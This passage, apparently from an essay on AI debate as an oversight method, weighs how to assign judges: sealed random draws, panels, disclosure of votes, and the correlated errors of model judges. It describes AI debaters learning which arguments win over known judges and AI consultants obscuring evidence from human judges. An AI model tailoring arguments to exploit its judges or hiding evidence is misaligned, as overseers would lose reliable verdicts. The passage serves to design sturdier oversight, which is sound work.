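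Two debates should go to the same judges if answering one question would largely settle the other. This conflicts with disclosure, because publishing the judges' names after the first debate tells the debaters in the second who will judge them. The organiser could delay publication until all the related debates are over. If the names are already public, it could make a new sealed draw and report the new verdict alongside the old one instead of replacing it. The same-judges rule also needs a time limit, or one lucky draw could determine who judges a whole subject, as it did for fourteen years in New York's stop-and-frisk cases.

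Finally, the organiser publishes the judges' names, their votes and the log. This answers the objection that nobody can examine the records of faceless judges, but it also gives debaters more material for studying the pool. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* mentions a compromise from peer review, which is to release a random subset of the reviewers' bids after the conference. An organiser could similarly publish every vote but only a sample of the judges' written reasons. The public could then count how often each judge favours each side, while debaters would learn less about why.

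### What the procedure costs

The most obvious drawback of random assignment is that the verdict depends on which judge is drawn. This hardly matters on most factual questions, as the 4.1% disagreement in the exam-marking study suggests. On contested questions, two equally careful developers who follow the same rules could get opposite answers. The choice is between this inconsistency and a single judge whose views decide every such question the same way.

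A sealed assignment also gives less protection when the pool is small, because debaters can learn in training which arguments work on all the judges in it. Refreshing the pool with judges the debater has not encountered would help, but any weaknesses they share with the old judges would remain.

Those shared weaknesses can be large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one statement follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Drawing judges from those nine could not have produced the right answer on those 51 items, although human annotators also disagreed on some of them. Kohli calculates that the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges on this set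 of items and up to 2.5 on two others. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, which is another reason to include people in the pool.

Sealing also makes it hard for judges to ask questions, since the questions can reveal who is asking. This probably harms their accuracy less in a debate than in a consultancy, where a single model advises the judge and faces no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews consultancy experiments in which many of the human judges' errors came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can bring up that evidence even if the judge doesn't ask.

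With AI judges, every judge in the pool can read the debate as it goes along and submit a question, and a neutral clerk can pass on one of them at random. The debaters then can't use the question to work out which judge will decide. This is better than having the clerk rewrite the deciding judge's questions to hide their style, because debaters could still recognize a judge that always asks for sources. The drawback is that the debaters spend some of their limited space answering points that don't matter to the deciding judge.

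### One question before three kinds of judge

Suppose a company asks whether to settle or fight a patent suit, and two AI debaters argue the two sides. After hearing general arguments, seven of the twelve judges in the pool would say settle and five would say fight, and nobody knows who is right. The table compares a sealed single judge, a sealed panel of three, and a fixed panel of three whose members the debaters know. The last column shows how often a second, independent draw would produce the opposite verdict.

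| Design | Chance of "settle" | Chance that a second draw reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed single judge | 58% | 49% |
| Sealed panel of three | 64% | 46% |
| Fixed known panel of three | 0% or 100%, depending on its members | No second draw |

The sealed panel is only slightly more stable than the single judge, because three judges are too few to reflect a 7–5 split reliably. A panel adds more stability when most of the pool agrees. If ten of the twelve judges would say "settle", a single judge would say so 83% of the time and a panel of three would say so 95% of the time.

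The fixed panel is perfectly stable, but whoever appoints it controls the answer. A developer who wanted the verdict "fight" could appoint two of the five judges who lean that way and get it every time. The verdicts would look consistent, and someone reading a fair log of the debates would find nothing wrong.

Knowing the panel also helps debaters more than it did in the appeals-court example, because AI judges often have the same weaknesses. If two of the three panel members had the same preferences as judge 1 in that example and all three voted independently, the argument written for judge 1 would win a majority 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the general argument. A known panel of similar judges is therefore almost as easy to write for as a single known judge.

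For a contested question like this one, the sealed panel is the best of the three designs, but in an AI debate all twelve judges could read the finished transcript, which would be better still. The company could then see that they split 7–5, which is more informative than a bare verdict because it shows that the arguments haven't settled the matter. Each judge would have one vote in twelve, which limits any one judge's influence without a draw. The developer can still shop by choosing the twelve, so the rules about the pool and the log matter as much as before. A capped draw remains useful when the judges are people, whose time is expensive, or when a company holds too many debates in training to get twelve verdicts on each.

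A fixed judge makes more sense for questions with known answers, where the developer can test the judges and keep the best one. In Kohli's three experiments, the best single model scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%, while the majority vote of all nine models scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%. Kohli identified the best model after seeing the results, and it wasn't the same in all three experiments, so a developer would need test questions close to the real ones to choose a judge in advance. The company with the patent suit can't choose its judge this way because it has no known answers to test against.
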